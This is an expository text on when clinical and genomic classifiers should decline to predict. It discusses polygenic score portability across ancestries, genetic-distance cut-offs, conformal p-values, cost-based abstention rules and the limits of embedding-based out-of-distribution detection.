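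Polygenic scores based on European data are less accurate in people of African ancestry. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, attribute 70–80% of this loss to differences in allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) extends the comparison to 52 traits. European-based scores kept 24% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry, 37% in people of East Asian ancestry and 51% in people of South Asian ancestry. The same two causes explained 82% of the loss in the African group, but only 34% and 25% in the two Asian groups. Most of the loss in the Asian groups therefore has other causes, which a distance computed from SNPs can reflect only indirectly.

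Polygenic scores transfer less well for some traits. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), substance use scores based on European data kept an average of 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

### A decline without clear borders

Such comparisons give one figure for each ancestry group. Ding and colleagues instead estimated accuracy for each person. They built scores for 84 traits from white British participants in the UK Biobank, then applied them to other UK Biobank participants and to 36,778 patients in ATLAS, a Los Angeles biobank.

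The accuracy of one person's score was estimated using at least 500 sets of SNP weights, all plausible given the training data. The person's score was computed with each set. If the scores barely differ, the training data determine that person's score well. The estimated accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of these scores to the trait's genetic variance. For example, a score variance of 0.15 and a genetic variance of 0.5 give an accuracy of 0.70.

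In ATLAS, the correlation between distance and estimated accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. Accuracy also fell with distance within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the furthest tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, the furthest tenth of European-ancestry patients and the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients both had an average accuracy of 0.71. About 6% of ATLAS patients fit none of the ancestry groups, and their estimated accuracy for height ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

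The −0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because distance is partly built into this measure of accuracy. For the simplest case, in which every SNP has a small effect, Ding and colleagues derive the approximation

accuracy = 1 − (σ_e² / σ_β²) × (D² / S)

Here σ_e² is the environmental variance, σ_β² is the variance of the SNP effects, D is the person's Mahalanobis distance from the training centre, and S is the sum of the person's squared SNP values. In the UK Biobank, D²/S rose almost exactly in line with the plain distance d, so under this model accuracy has to fall with distance.

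A comparison with measured height is better evidence. The researchers sorted ATLAS patients into 20 ranges of genetic distance and calculated the squared correlation between score and measured height in each. This squared correlation fell as distance grew (the correlation between the two was −0.92), so the decline is not just a product of the model.

The accuracy estimates are also upper bounds, because the model assumes that every SNP has the same effect in everyone. The model fails for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that people of African ancestry have fewer of on average. One SNP that strongly affects neutrophil counts is common in that group, but it was so rare in the training data that the researchers had excluded it. As genetic distance increased across ATLAS, the polygenic score rose while the measured counts fell. The estimated accuracy for African Americans was too high,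 although their genetic distance would still have marked them as unlike the training population.

### How much distance reveals about one person

In a direct reply, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared predictions with people's actual traits. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 white British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 others. They calculated genetic distance from 40 components and scaled it so that the training sample averaged 1. On this scale, Han Chinese people in Beijing average about 102 and Yoruba people in Nigeria about 193.

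When the researchers grouped people by genetic distance, the score's accuracy for height fell almost steadily as distance increased, much as Ding and colleagues had found. But distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in the squared difference between each person's predicted and actual height. For most of the 15 traits, distance explained less of the variation in squared error than the Townsend index, a measure of material deprivation, which never explained more than 0.53%.

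The 0.51% does not show that distance is a poor guide to expected accuracy, because even a perfect guide would score low on this test. Suppose a polygenic score explains 20% of the variation in a trait for half the population and 5% for the other half, and genetic distance perfectly separates the two halves. If the errors follow bell curves and the trait varies equally in both halves, distance still explains only about 0.4% of the variation in squared errors. Most of any one person's error comes from causes outside the score, so some people in the first half will have large errors and many in the second will have small ones.

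The two studies are therefore compatible. A distance cut-off can raise the average accuracy among the patients it accepts without identifying which individual predictions will be wrong. The comparison with deprivation is more troubling, because both measures were subject to the same noise. A clinic that declines patients for genetic distance alone may be ignoring a social difference that matters just as much.

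The right cut-off also depends on the trait. For several white blood cell traits, group accuracy was near zero even at short distances. Wang and colleagues re-estimated SNP effects in people outside the training sample but fairly close to it. The effect reversed direction for 31.7% of the SNPs for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. They suggest that natural selection on the immune system has varied between times and places. A cut-off that works well for height could accept many patients for whom a lymphocyte score is useless.

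For diseases, the trend depends on which measure the clinic uses. In the type 2 diabetes test, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant at medium and large genetic distances, while the share of people with the disease who were flagged generally rose with distance. One possible reason is that the researchers had fixed the "high risk" threshold in the training sample. A group with higher scores will have more people above that threshold, so the test will flag more of its cases even if the score ranks people no better.

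### Why 12 SNPs are rarely enough

All of these distances use far more SNPs than a small diagnostic panel contains. Suppose the chosen version of every SNP has a frequency of 0.45 in the training population and 0.55 in a second population, and that the SNPs are independent. A laboratory adds up each person's copies and sets a cut-off that accepts 95% of the training population. Using a bell-curve approximation, the results are:

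| SNPs | Average total, training population | Average total, second population | Standard deviation | Second population accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 100 | 90 | 110 | 7.0 | 12% |
| 300 | 270 | 330 | 12.2 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 22.2 | practically none |

The gap between the two populations' averages grows in proportion to the number of SNPs, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 12 SNPs, the populations overlap so much that three quarters of the profiles from the second population pass.

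Real laboratories need more SNPs than this, because neighbouring SNPs carry some of the same information. The example also assumes that the laboratory knows which versions are more common in the second population, but a real system may have to detect a population nobody expected.

Studies of real populations show a similar pattern. *FSTruct* (2022) reports that when software estimates how much of a person's ancestry comes from each of several groups, using few genetic markers makes everyone look like a nearly equal mixture. Differences emerge as researchers add markers. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* (2016) cites earlier work in which, with many thousands of markers, people from geographically separated populations were always more similar to their own group than to the other. But it also reports that some overlap remained between samples of Maya and Surui people, two Indigenous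 groups in the Americas.

A small panel of SNPs can reveal ancestry if allele frequencies differ enough between populations. If each of 12 SNPs had an allele frequency of 0.1 in one population and 0.9 in another, the average allele counts per person would be 2.4 and 21.6, and the two populations would hardly overlap. gGAN's frequency filter instead favours SNPs with similar frequencies across populations.

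A compatibility score may therefore need much more data than the classifier. A dengue clinic could predict severity from 12 SNPs but would have to measure thousands to check whether the patient resembles the training population. This adds little work for laboratories that already use genome-wide arrays, but a clinic with a cheap 12-SNP test would need a different test.

A drawback of the extra data is that a person can be far from the training population across the whole genome but typical of it at the panel's 12 positions. Among Ding and colleagues' 84 traits, the correlation between genetic distance and accuracy was weakest, at −0.71, for lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. This trait also had the fewest causal SNPs. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring ancestry in the regions around a score's own SNPs, which might suit a small panel better.

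### Restricting, refusing or adapting

The simplest safeguard is to offer a score only to people of a stated ancestry. *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* (2021) reviewed reports from companies that sold polygenic scores and found that two, Ambry Genetics and Myriad Genetics, offered theirs only to people of "European ancestry". The article notes that other clinical genetic tests don't have this restriction. Ambry later stopped offering its score, while Myriad launched a breast cancer score for women of all ancestries.

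A clinic can also apply such a rule by measuring ancestry instead of asking patients about it. *Integrating Polygenic Scores into Multifactorial Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Forer, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a centre in western Austria does this for a 313-SNP breast cancer score built from European-ancestry data. The laboratory compares each patient with 938 people from around the world on a PCA map and assigns an ancestry based on the nearest ones. If the result is uncertain or non-European, the patient gets no score. In the first year, this excluded one of 17 women. Forer and colleagues don't test whether the check declines the right patients.

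A European-only rule may be too strict, because it would exclude Latina women, for whom the same 313-SNP score worked almost as well in Los Angeles as it did for women of European ancestry. In *Generalizability of PGS313 for breast cancer risk in a Los Angeles biobank* (2024), the chance that a woman with breast cancer scored higher than one without it was 0.70 for European ancestry, 0.68 for Latina women, 0.64 for East Asian ancestry and 0.61 for African ancestry. However, the score's link with hormone-receptor-positive cancers, a major subtype, was detectable only in the European group, which is some reason for caution.

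Adding more groups to the list of eligible ancestries doesn't solve the problem, because a score that performs well in one African population could do badly in another. According to *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023), accuracy varies as much among African ancestries as among continental groups outside Africa.

A cut-off based on measured genetic distance avoids ancestry labels. For height predictions, it would treat the furthest tenth of European-ancestry patients in ATLAS about the same as the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients, whereas a European-only rule accepts the first group and excludes the second. It can also handle people who fit no ancestry group. But it would still refuse some populations far more often than others, and it does not improve predictions for the people it refuses.

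Other researchers try to adapt the prediction. The eMERGE Network, a US consortium, is returning risk results for ten diseases to 25,000 people. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues describe its method in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* (2024). The network's laboratory uses a person's principal components to estimate the average score μ and standard deviation σ for people with similar principal components. It then reports whether the adjusted score, (raw score − μ)/σ, is high. For example, if the raw score is 2.0, the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the adjusted score is 2. *Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework* (2026) similarly compares a person's score with the one expected from their mix of ancestries.

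This adjustment prevents a population from receiving too many "high risk" results just because its raw scores run high, but it does not make the results equally informative for everyone. In the eMERGE validation, a high breast cancer score multiplied the odds of disease by 2.47 in people of European ancestry but by only 1.61 in African Americans. The adjusted score can therefore hide a loss of accuracy that genetic distance would reveal. eMERGE's laboratory staff also check a PCA plot of each batch for outliers.

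Another approach adapts the model to each patient. In *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, Li and Cui (2026) used measurements of gene activity, microRNA or methylation in the tumour to predict whether cancer patients would die, or see their disease progress, within two years. For each new patient, the system uses 30 principal components to find the 100 training patients closest in inherited DNA. It gives their data to TabPFN, a pretrained network that can learn from a set of examples without retraining. The full version also adds genetically more distant patients whose tumour measurements resemble those of the first 100.

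The researchers tested the system on patients of African ancestry in 18 tasks covering three cancers. The full version had the highest average AUROC in 10 tasks, using only the 100 neighbours was best in 2, and using all the African-ancestry training patients as one group was best in 6. Averaged over all 18 tasks, the full version's AUROC was 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.67 for the single ancestry group and the 0.66 for neighbours alone.

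Li and Cui also prove that an ideal model given a person's exact position can't do worse than one given only their group, because the position determines the group. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover models trained on limited data, and 100 neighbours may be too few to learn from.

The paper describes no refusal step. The system can always find 100 nearest patients, so a patient from a population missing from the training data would still get a prediction, based on 100 genetically distant people. The system already computes those distances, so their average could serve as a nearest-neighbour compatibility score with almost no extra computation.

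## Setting the threshold and checking that it holds

A compatibility score works as a safeguard only after someone decides how much a profile can differ from the training population before the system declines to answer. In the examples below, a higher score means a greater difference, as with distances.

### Fixing the acceptance rate

The simplest method, which requires no OOD profiles, is to fix the acceptance rate, often at 95%. Developers hold some in-distribution profiles out of training, score them, and set the cut-off so that 95% of them score below it. With 200 such profiles, the cut-off falls between the 190th and 191st smallest scores.

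Setting the cut-off on the training profiles avoids having to set other profiles aside, but it tends to make the cut-off too strict. A network fits its training profiles more closely than new ones, so new patients from the same population can get higher scores, as if they were less like that population. In the sarcoma network of Alom and colleagues, sarcomas held out of training had significantly higher scores than those used in it (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵). If scores follow a bell curve and new patients average half a standard deviation higher, a cut-off that accepts 95% of training profiles will accept only about 87% of new ones.

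Even when the acceptance rate really is 95%, many refusals can be mistakes. Suppose a score accepts 95% of suitable profiles and catches 93% of OOD ones, which is close to the best St. Jude result for sarcomas. Among 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| OOD patients | OOD profiles refused | Suitable profiles refused | Share of refusals that are mistaken | OOD profiles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
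| 10 (1%) | 9.3 | 49.5 | 84% | 0.7 |
| 50 (5%) | 46.5 | 47.5 | 51% | 3.5 |
| 200 (20%) | 186 | 40 | 18% | 14 |

The score is equally good in all three rows, and only the mix of patients differs. With 1% OOD patients, the acceptance rate would have to rise to about 99% for half the refusals to be correct, assuming the looser cut-off still caught 93% of OOD profiles.

### Conformal p-values

A percentile estimated from a few dozen profiles can be well off. Conformal p-values give a guarantee that holds for small samples and works with any score. Developers first train the score, then collect n in-distribution profiles that played no part in the training, called the calibration set. For each new patient, the system computes

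p = (1 + number of calibration profiles at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration profiles are at least as unusual as the new patient's, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04, and a system with a 5% threshold makes no prediction.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an in-distribution patient has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the same holds for any other level. This relies on exchangeability, meaning the n calibration profiles and the new patient's profile are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the strangest, a 2 in n + 1 chance of being among the two strangest, and so on.

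Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable, but patients from another city or profiles from a new array generally aren't exchangeable with the old ones. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires the score to be trained independently of the calibration data, which rules out reusing training profiles for calibration.

The p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration profiles. With 18 profiles the minimum is 5.3%, so a system using a 5% threshold would never decline a profile. With 19 the minimum is exactly 5%, and the system declines any profile more unusual than all 19. A 1% threshold requires at least 99 calibration profiles.

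The guarantee limits mistaken refusals but not missed OOD profiles. It would hold even if the scores were random, in which case the test would refuse 5% of suitable patients and accept 95% of unsuitable ones. A profile with no minor alleles can get the best possible density score, and therefore a p-value of 1, even when it comes from outside the training population.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but a hospital has only one. With 19 calibration profiles, about 14% of hospitals would get a cut-off that refuses more than 10% of their suitable patients, compared with fewer than 1% of hospitals with 199 profiles. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for a hospital's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and at every cut-off at once. A classifier using these stricter p-values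 sometimes detects fewer outliers.

A clinic may care more about the share of its refusals that are mistaken. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it on average when applied to conformal p-values. The procedure requires the clinic to handle patients in batches. To keep the rate at 10% in a batch of 1,000, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1/1,000, then refuses the k patients with the smallest p-values. Refusing just ten patients would require ten p-values of 0.001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 999 calibration profiles.

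### Lists of possible lymphoma subtypes

Developers can also compute a p-value for each possible diagnosis by measuring how unusual the patient would be among people with that diagnosis. The system then lists every diagnosis with a p-value above 5%. According to *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, which uses the method on microscope slides, the list contains the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time if the data are exchangeable. A list with one diagnosis is an ordinary answer, while a longer list means the diagnosis is ambiguous. An empty list would mean the patient fits none of the possible diagnoses.

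*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a common blood cancer. The classifier uses 20 measurements of gene activity to assign a tumour to one of three subtypes. In a separate group of 789 patients, the classifier alone misclassified 129. The conformal version gave a single subtype to 482 patients and made 26 errors in all, so at most 5.4% of its single answers were wrong. It marked 112 of the 129 misclassified patients as uncertain.

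The price was that 307 patients got no single answer. The ordinary classifier would have been right about nearly two thirds of them.

The new group differed from the original data in a statistical test (p = 0.017), so exchangeability did not hold. The lists still contained the true subtype about 97% of the time. That is encouraging, but both groups were measured on the same kind of chip, and Papangelou and colleagues cite other research in which shifts often broke the guarantee.

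Their data also included 278 patients whose tumours had not been assigned to any of the three subtypes. The system gave 84 of them (30.2%) a single subtype, 145 two subtypes and 49 all three, so none got an empty list. These tumours overlap with two of the known subtypes, so some may be ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. But a strangeness measure based on the classifier's own output is poorly suited to producing empty lists, because a patient who scores 95% for some class will look like an ordinary member of it.

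The 5% error rate is an average over all patients, and the rate for a rare subtype can be much higher. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction compares each patient only with calibration profiles from the same class. At the 5% level, every class needs at least 19 calibration profiles. The 65 classes in the sarcoma collection would therefore need at least 1,235 profiles, more than the whole collection contains.

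### Weighing errors against refusals

A fixed acceptance rate takes no account of what a refusal costs. Chow's rule starts from the costs. Suppose an error costs E, a refusal costs R, and the most probable diagnosis has probability p_max. Giving that diagnosis has an expected cost of E × (1 − p_max), so refusing is cheaper when

p_max < 1 − R/E

The cut-off is 0.9 if an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, and 0.5 if it is twice as bad. With two possible diagnoses, p_max is never below 0.5, so refusing is never worthwhile if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

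One kind of error is often worse than another. Suppose that missing a severe dengue case carries a penalty of 20, a false alarm 1 and a refusal 0.5. If the probability of severe disease is s, the expected penalty is 1 − s for answering "severe" and 20s for answering "mild". The expected penalty is lowest when the classifier answers "severe" if s is above 50%, answers "mild" if s is below 2.5%, and refuses in between. A single cut-off on p_max can't produce this policy, because it would treat a 90% probability of mild disease the same way as a 90% probability of severe disease.

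Few clinics could agree on such costs. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) describe an alternative called bounded abstention. The clinic either limits the share of patients refused or refuses as few as it can while meeting a performance target. For example, the British health service's guideline for software that detects diabetic eye disease sets a target of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If total cost rises with every refusal and falls as performance improves, developers can find the rule with the lowest total cost by trying different limits, so both approaches can produce the same rule.

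### The 0.9 cut-off in tumour diagnosis

On the Heidelberg classifier's reference tumours, Capper and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.84 gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and 0.96 gave the highest specificity. After trying some other cases, they chose 0.9, which lies between the two. They did not derive this value from how bad an error is compared with a refusal, as Chow's rule does. Under that rule, 0.84 would suit a laboratory that considers an error about six times as bad as a refusal. The ratio is ten for 0.9 and 25 for 0.96.

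In practice, the Heidelberg pathologists treated 0.9 as a flexible cutoff. They would probably accept a score down to 0.84 if there was no strong evidence against the result, and they generally discarded scores below 0.5. For scores in between, they used the result as a hint about what to test next. For example, a score of 0.75 for one type of tumour might lead them to sequence the *BRAF* gene, which could support that diagnosis. They were more willing to accept a low score if the sample contained few tumour cells.

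Later studies have largely reused these cut-offs. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* applied 0.9 to version 12.8, and 135 of 163 children's tumours reached it at the family level. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* kept version 11's cut-off of 0.84 for version 12.5, but acknowledged that the best cut-off for the new version had not been fully investigated. Lee and colleagues sort their own classifier's results by the Heidelberg cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.5.

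The choice of cut-off affects a fair number of patients. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.84 gave seven more of the 75 children a specific subclass.

Sill and colleagues report that version 12.8 is 95% accurate at the subclass level and that its scores are well calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 90% of in-distribution tumours that score 0.9 have the diagnosis the classifier gives. Calibration does not determine how many patients the classifier refuses. Among the 163 children's tumours, 17% scored below 0.9. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* reports that 44% of 232 small brain biopsies scored below 0.9 with version 11.

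A conformal cut-off, by contrast, holds mistaken refusals to 5% but does not control how many of the accepted diagnoses are correct. A laboratory that wants to control both needs to check the rate of mistaken refusals and the accuracy of the accepted diagnoses.

Neither kind of calibration covers unfamiliar tumours. *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* reports a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 99.9% at the 0.9 cut-off, but these figures, like crossNN's accuracy, don't cover tumours whose class is missing from the training data.

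### Combining ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Chow's rule relies on probabilities that the classifier learned from its training population. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, keep his fixed cost of refusal but allow the new patients to differ. Their method takes a batch of unlabelled new patients and considers every classifier that agrees with all the training labels. It then picks the refusals that minimise the worst total cost any of those classifiers could imply. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs α, the expected cost per patient is at most

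α × T + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

Here n is the number of training patients and also the number of new patients. T, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how little the two groups overlap, and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. If the training data do not cover a region that contains 10% of the new patients but otherwise match them, T is 0.1, so the first term accounts for refusing that 10%.

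The second term shows how much training data the guarantee requires. For a weighted sum of 12 SNPs, d is 13, and the term is 0.04 with 10,000 training patients but 2.1 with the 102 from Recife. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is uninformative for the Recife sample. The theorem also assumes that the same rule links profile to outcome in both groups, so it does not cover concept shift.

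Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a rule that weighs ambiguity and unfamiliarity together. Let p(x) be the frequency of profile x among in-distribution patients and q(x) its frequency among OOD patients. The rule assigns a cost c_in to refusing an in-distribution patient, c_out to accepting an OOD patient and 1 − c_in − c_out to misdiagnosing an in-distribution patient. Comparing the expected costs of answering and refusing, then dividing by p(x), shows that the system should refuse when

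(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p_max) + c_out × q(x)/p(x) > c_in

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures unfamiliarity. With c_out = 0, this becomes Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, misdiagnoses carry no penalty and the rule depends only on unfamiliarity.

Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.1. The system then answers only if p_max is at least 0.875 + 0.125 × q(x)/p(x), so a stranger profile needs a more confident diagnosis:

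| Top probability | q(x)/p(x) | Probability required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.90 | Answer |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | Refuse, mainly because the patient is ambiguous |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | Refuse, mainly because the patient is unfamiliar |
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.94 | Refuse, for both reasons together |

The third patient shows why a confidence cut-off alone can fail. A classifier can be nearly certain about a profile that is far more common among out-of-distribution (OOD) patients than in its training population. Narasimhan and colleagues give examples where, for this reason, a confidence cut-off leads to arbitrarily bad decisions.

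In practice, q(x)/p(x) is hard to estimate because nobody knows the distribution of future OOD patients. If developers can use a hospital's recent patients as a contrast set, they can train a discriminator to estimate the ratio. Otherwise, they can substitute a score built from in-distribution data alone, such as a distance. But a distance of 12 is not a ratio of frequencies, so someone still has to decide how much confidence it should outweigh. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the errors in the two estimates limit the rule's extra loss, which helps only if those errors are small. Their experiments used images, so the rule still needs to be tested on genetic profiles.

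### Tuning on known errors

A laboratory that already knows some of its classifier's mistakes can choose the cut-off that best separates them from the correct predictions. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a classifier that predicts whether acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, has a mutation in the *NPM1* gene, which affects early treatment. A molecular test can take several weeks, but flow cytometry, which measures light signals from thousands of individual cells, is available early.

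The researchers trained the classifier on 172 patients treated in Bordeaux in 2019 and 2020. They tested it on 156 patients measured with the same protocol between 2013 and 2018, and on 242 measured with a different protocol and different fluorescent dyes. They scored each patient by fitting a bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of several, to 1,000 of the patient's cells and calculating how far the fitted distribution diverged from that of the training cells.

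The researchers used 20% of the test patients for calibration and the other 80% for evaluation. For each possible cut-off, they calculated the shares of correct and wrong predictions it would retain. They chose the cut-off where the correct share exceeded the wrong share by the most, which maximises the Youden index for detecting errors.

Over 20 random splits, the system refused 31% of patients on average. The classifier was wrong for 33% of the refused patients and 13% of the accepted ones, compared with 19% overall. Refusal therefore prevented slightly more than half the errors, but two thirds of the withheld predictions were correct.

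Nearly all the benefit came from the patients measured with the different protocol. For them, at a typical cut-off, the system kept about 60% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones. It refused fewer than 5% of the patients from earlier years, although the classifier was wrong for 16% of them. Their profiles closely resembled the training data, so the errors had some cause other than unfamiliar profiles. These figures imply an error rate of about 8% among the accepted patients measured with the different protocol, half the rate among the patients from earlier years.

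The largest-gap criterion compares shares of correct and wrong predictions rather than their numbers. Because there were about four correct predictions for every wrong one, it implicitly treats one avoided error as worth about four needless refusals, even if a clinic would weigh them differently. As alternatives, Legrand and colleagues mention requiring a certain accuracy among accepted patients or capping refusals so that human reviewers aren't overloaded.

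A calibration group of about 80 patients would contain only about 15 errors, so the cut-off depends on very few cases. The calibration patients also came from the same two groups as the evaluation patients. The results therefore show how the method works once a laboratory has collected confirmed diagnoses under the new conditions. A cut-off tuned this way may not suit a third protocol.

### Risk-coverage curves

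A risk-coverage curve shows the results of every possible cut-off. Developers rank the test patients from most to least acceptable, then plot the error rate among those accepted (the risk) against the proportion accepted (the coverage). If refusals were random, the curve would be flat on average. With a perfect score, all misclassified patients would be refused before any correctly classified ones.

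Each of the two medical studies gives one point on such a curve, along with the error rate at full coverage:

| Task | Error rate with no refusals | Coverage with refusals | Error rate among accepted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma subtype | 16% | 61% | at most 5.4% |
| *NPM1* mutation | 19% | 69% | 13% |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show that one method is better. In either case, a perfect score would have removed every error while accepting more than 80% of patients.

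The left end of the curve is unreliable because it is based on few patients. Suppose a test ranks ten patients and the classifier misclassifies the fourth, ninth and tenth. The risk is 0% at 30% coverage, 25% at 40%, 12.5% at 80% and 30% at full coverage. Someone who picked 30% coverage because it had no errors would be relying on results from three patients.

A curve drawn only from in-distribution patients doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar ones. Developers can add OOD profiles in the proportion they expect and count every accepted patient with a new disease type as an error. For example, the score that accepts 95% of suitable profiles and catches 93% of OOD ones could be paired with a classifier that is wrong about 4% of suitable patients, whether or not the score accepts them. If 5% of patients have a new type, refusal lowers the error rate from 8.8% to 4.4%, with 91% coverage.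 If only 1% do, the error rate falls from 5.0% to 4.1%, with 94% coverage.

The error rate can also be the wrong measure of risk when one outcome is much more common than the other, as in the Recife group. Shrikumar and colleagues show that which patients a classifier should decline depends on the measure. Declining to classify patients with predicted probabilities near 50% suits overall accuracy, but a clinic that wants the highest sensitivity at 90% specificity may need to decline a quite different group.

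### When the laboratory or the patients change

A cut-off is specific to a particular classifier, measurement process and mix of patients. The score for the newborn's cerebellum fell from above 0.9 to below 0.9 when the laboratory used a newer array. Tralongo and colleagues recommend stating the classifier version in reports, because a changed result may reflect new tumour categories rather than a change in the tumour. Reports should also state the cut-off.

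The refusal rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. A system meant to refuse 5% of suitable patients should refuse about 10 in 200, and would refuse 20 or more by chance well under 1% of the time. An increase could come from a change in the patients or in the measurements. The laboratory can find out which by measuring some stored samples again with the new process. If their scores have shifted, the measurements have changed, and the laboratory can use the repeated samples to set a new cut-off.

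Hospitals can also combine the conformal p-values of many patients to test whether a batch differs from the calibration set. Fisher's method, a common way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not. Bates and colleagues provide a correction. They calculate that without it, when new patients outnumber calibration profiles three to one, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time in large samples.

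If only the proportions of familiar groups have changed, developers can reweight the calibration set instead of replacing it. Suppose children made up 10% of the calibration set but are now 30% of patients. Each child's profile gets a weight of 3 and each adult's a weight of 0.78. This keeps mistaken refusals near 5% in the new mix, but it treats the larger share of children as suitable patients, which is sensible only if the classifier works for children. Developers also can't reweight a group that has no one in the calibration set.

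A change in how common a disease is can make a confidence cut-off unreliable, even if profiles look the same within each diagnosis. Suppose a dengue classifier was trained on a group in which three quarters of patients had severe disease, and it gives a new patient a 90% probability of severe disease. The patient's profile has tripled the odds, from 3 to 9. In a clinic where only 5% of patients become severely ill, the same profile gives a probability of 14%, but the uncorrected output would still pass a cut-off of 0.9. Shrikumar and colleagues apply a known method that estimates the new proportions from unlabelled patients and corrects the probabilities before deciding which profiles to decline.

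A steady refusal rate does not show that the system still works. The Bordeaux patients from earlier years had almost no refusals but a 16% error rate. The laboratory can detect such errors only from confirmed diagnoses, which it has to collect for accepted patients as well as refused ones. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted patients is below 5%, it would need 59 randomly chosen accepted patients with no errors.

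## When the score misses an unsuitable profile or refuses a suitable one

A compatibility score can fail by accepting a patient whom the classifier will misdiagnose, or by refusing one whom it would have diagnosed correctly. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Some errors of both kinds remain at any useful cut-off, because the score measures how unusual a profile looks, and the classifier can misdiagnose a typical profile or correctly diagnose an unusual one.

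### Features that leave out the difference

Suppose a laboratory trains a network to separate tumour types A and B. Site 1 is 90% methylated in type A and 10% in type B, while site 2 is 10% methylated in both. The network can separate the types using site 1 alone, so its embedding may ignore site 2. The laboratory then tests a tumour of an unknown type that is 90% methylated at site 1 and 80% at site 2. The raw data clearly match neither A nor B, but if the embedding ignores site 2, it places the tumour exactly where it places type A, and no distance measured in the embedding can tell them apart.

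In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a general case against detecting unfamiliar inputs with scores taken from classifiers trained only on known classes. In one demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 with about 95% accuracy, then showed it pictures of dogs. The embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.537).

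Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of this error any distance measure could avoid. They used embeddings from four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each of three collections of unfamiliar images, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, and tested it on new ones. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused some unfamiliar images with familiar ones, and they call this remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a detector with curved boundaries might separate embeddings that a linear one can't.

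Some of the error also came from embedding directions that carry no useful information about the unfamiliar images. When the researchers used those images to choose the most informative directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on the others. A laboratory that tunes its distance score on sarcomas could therefore make it worse at detecting another kind of tumour.

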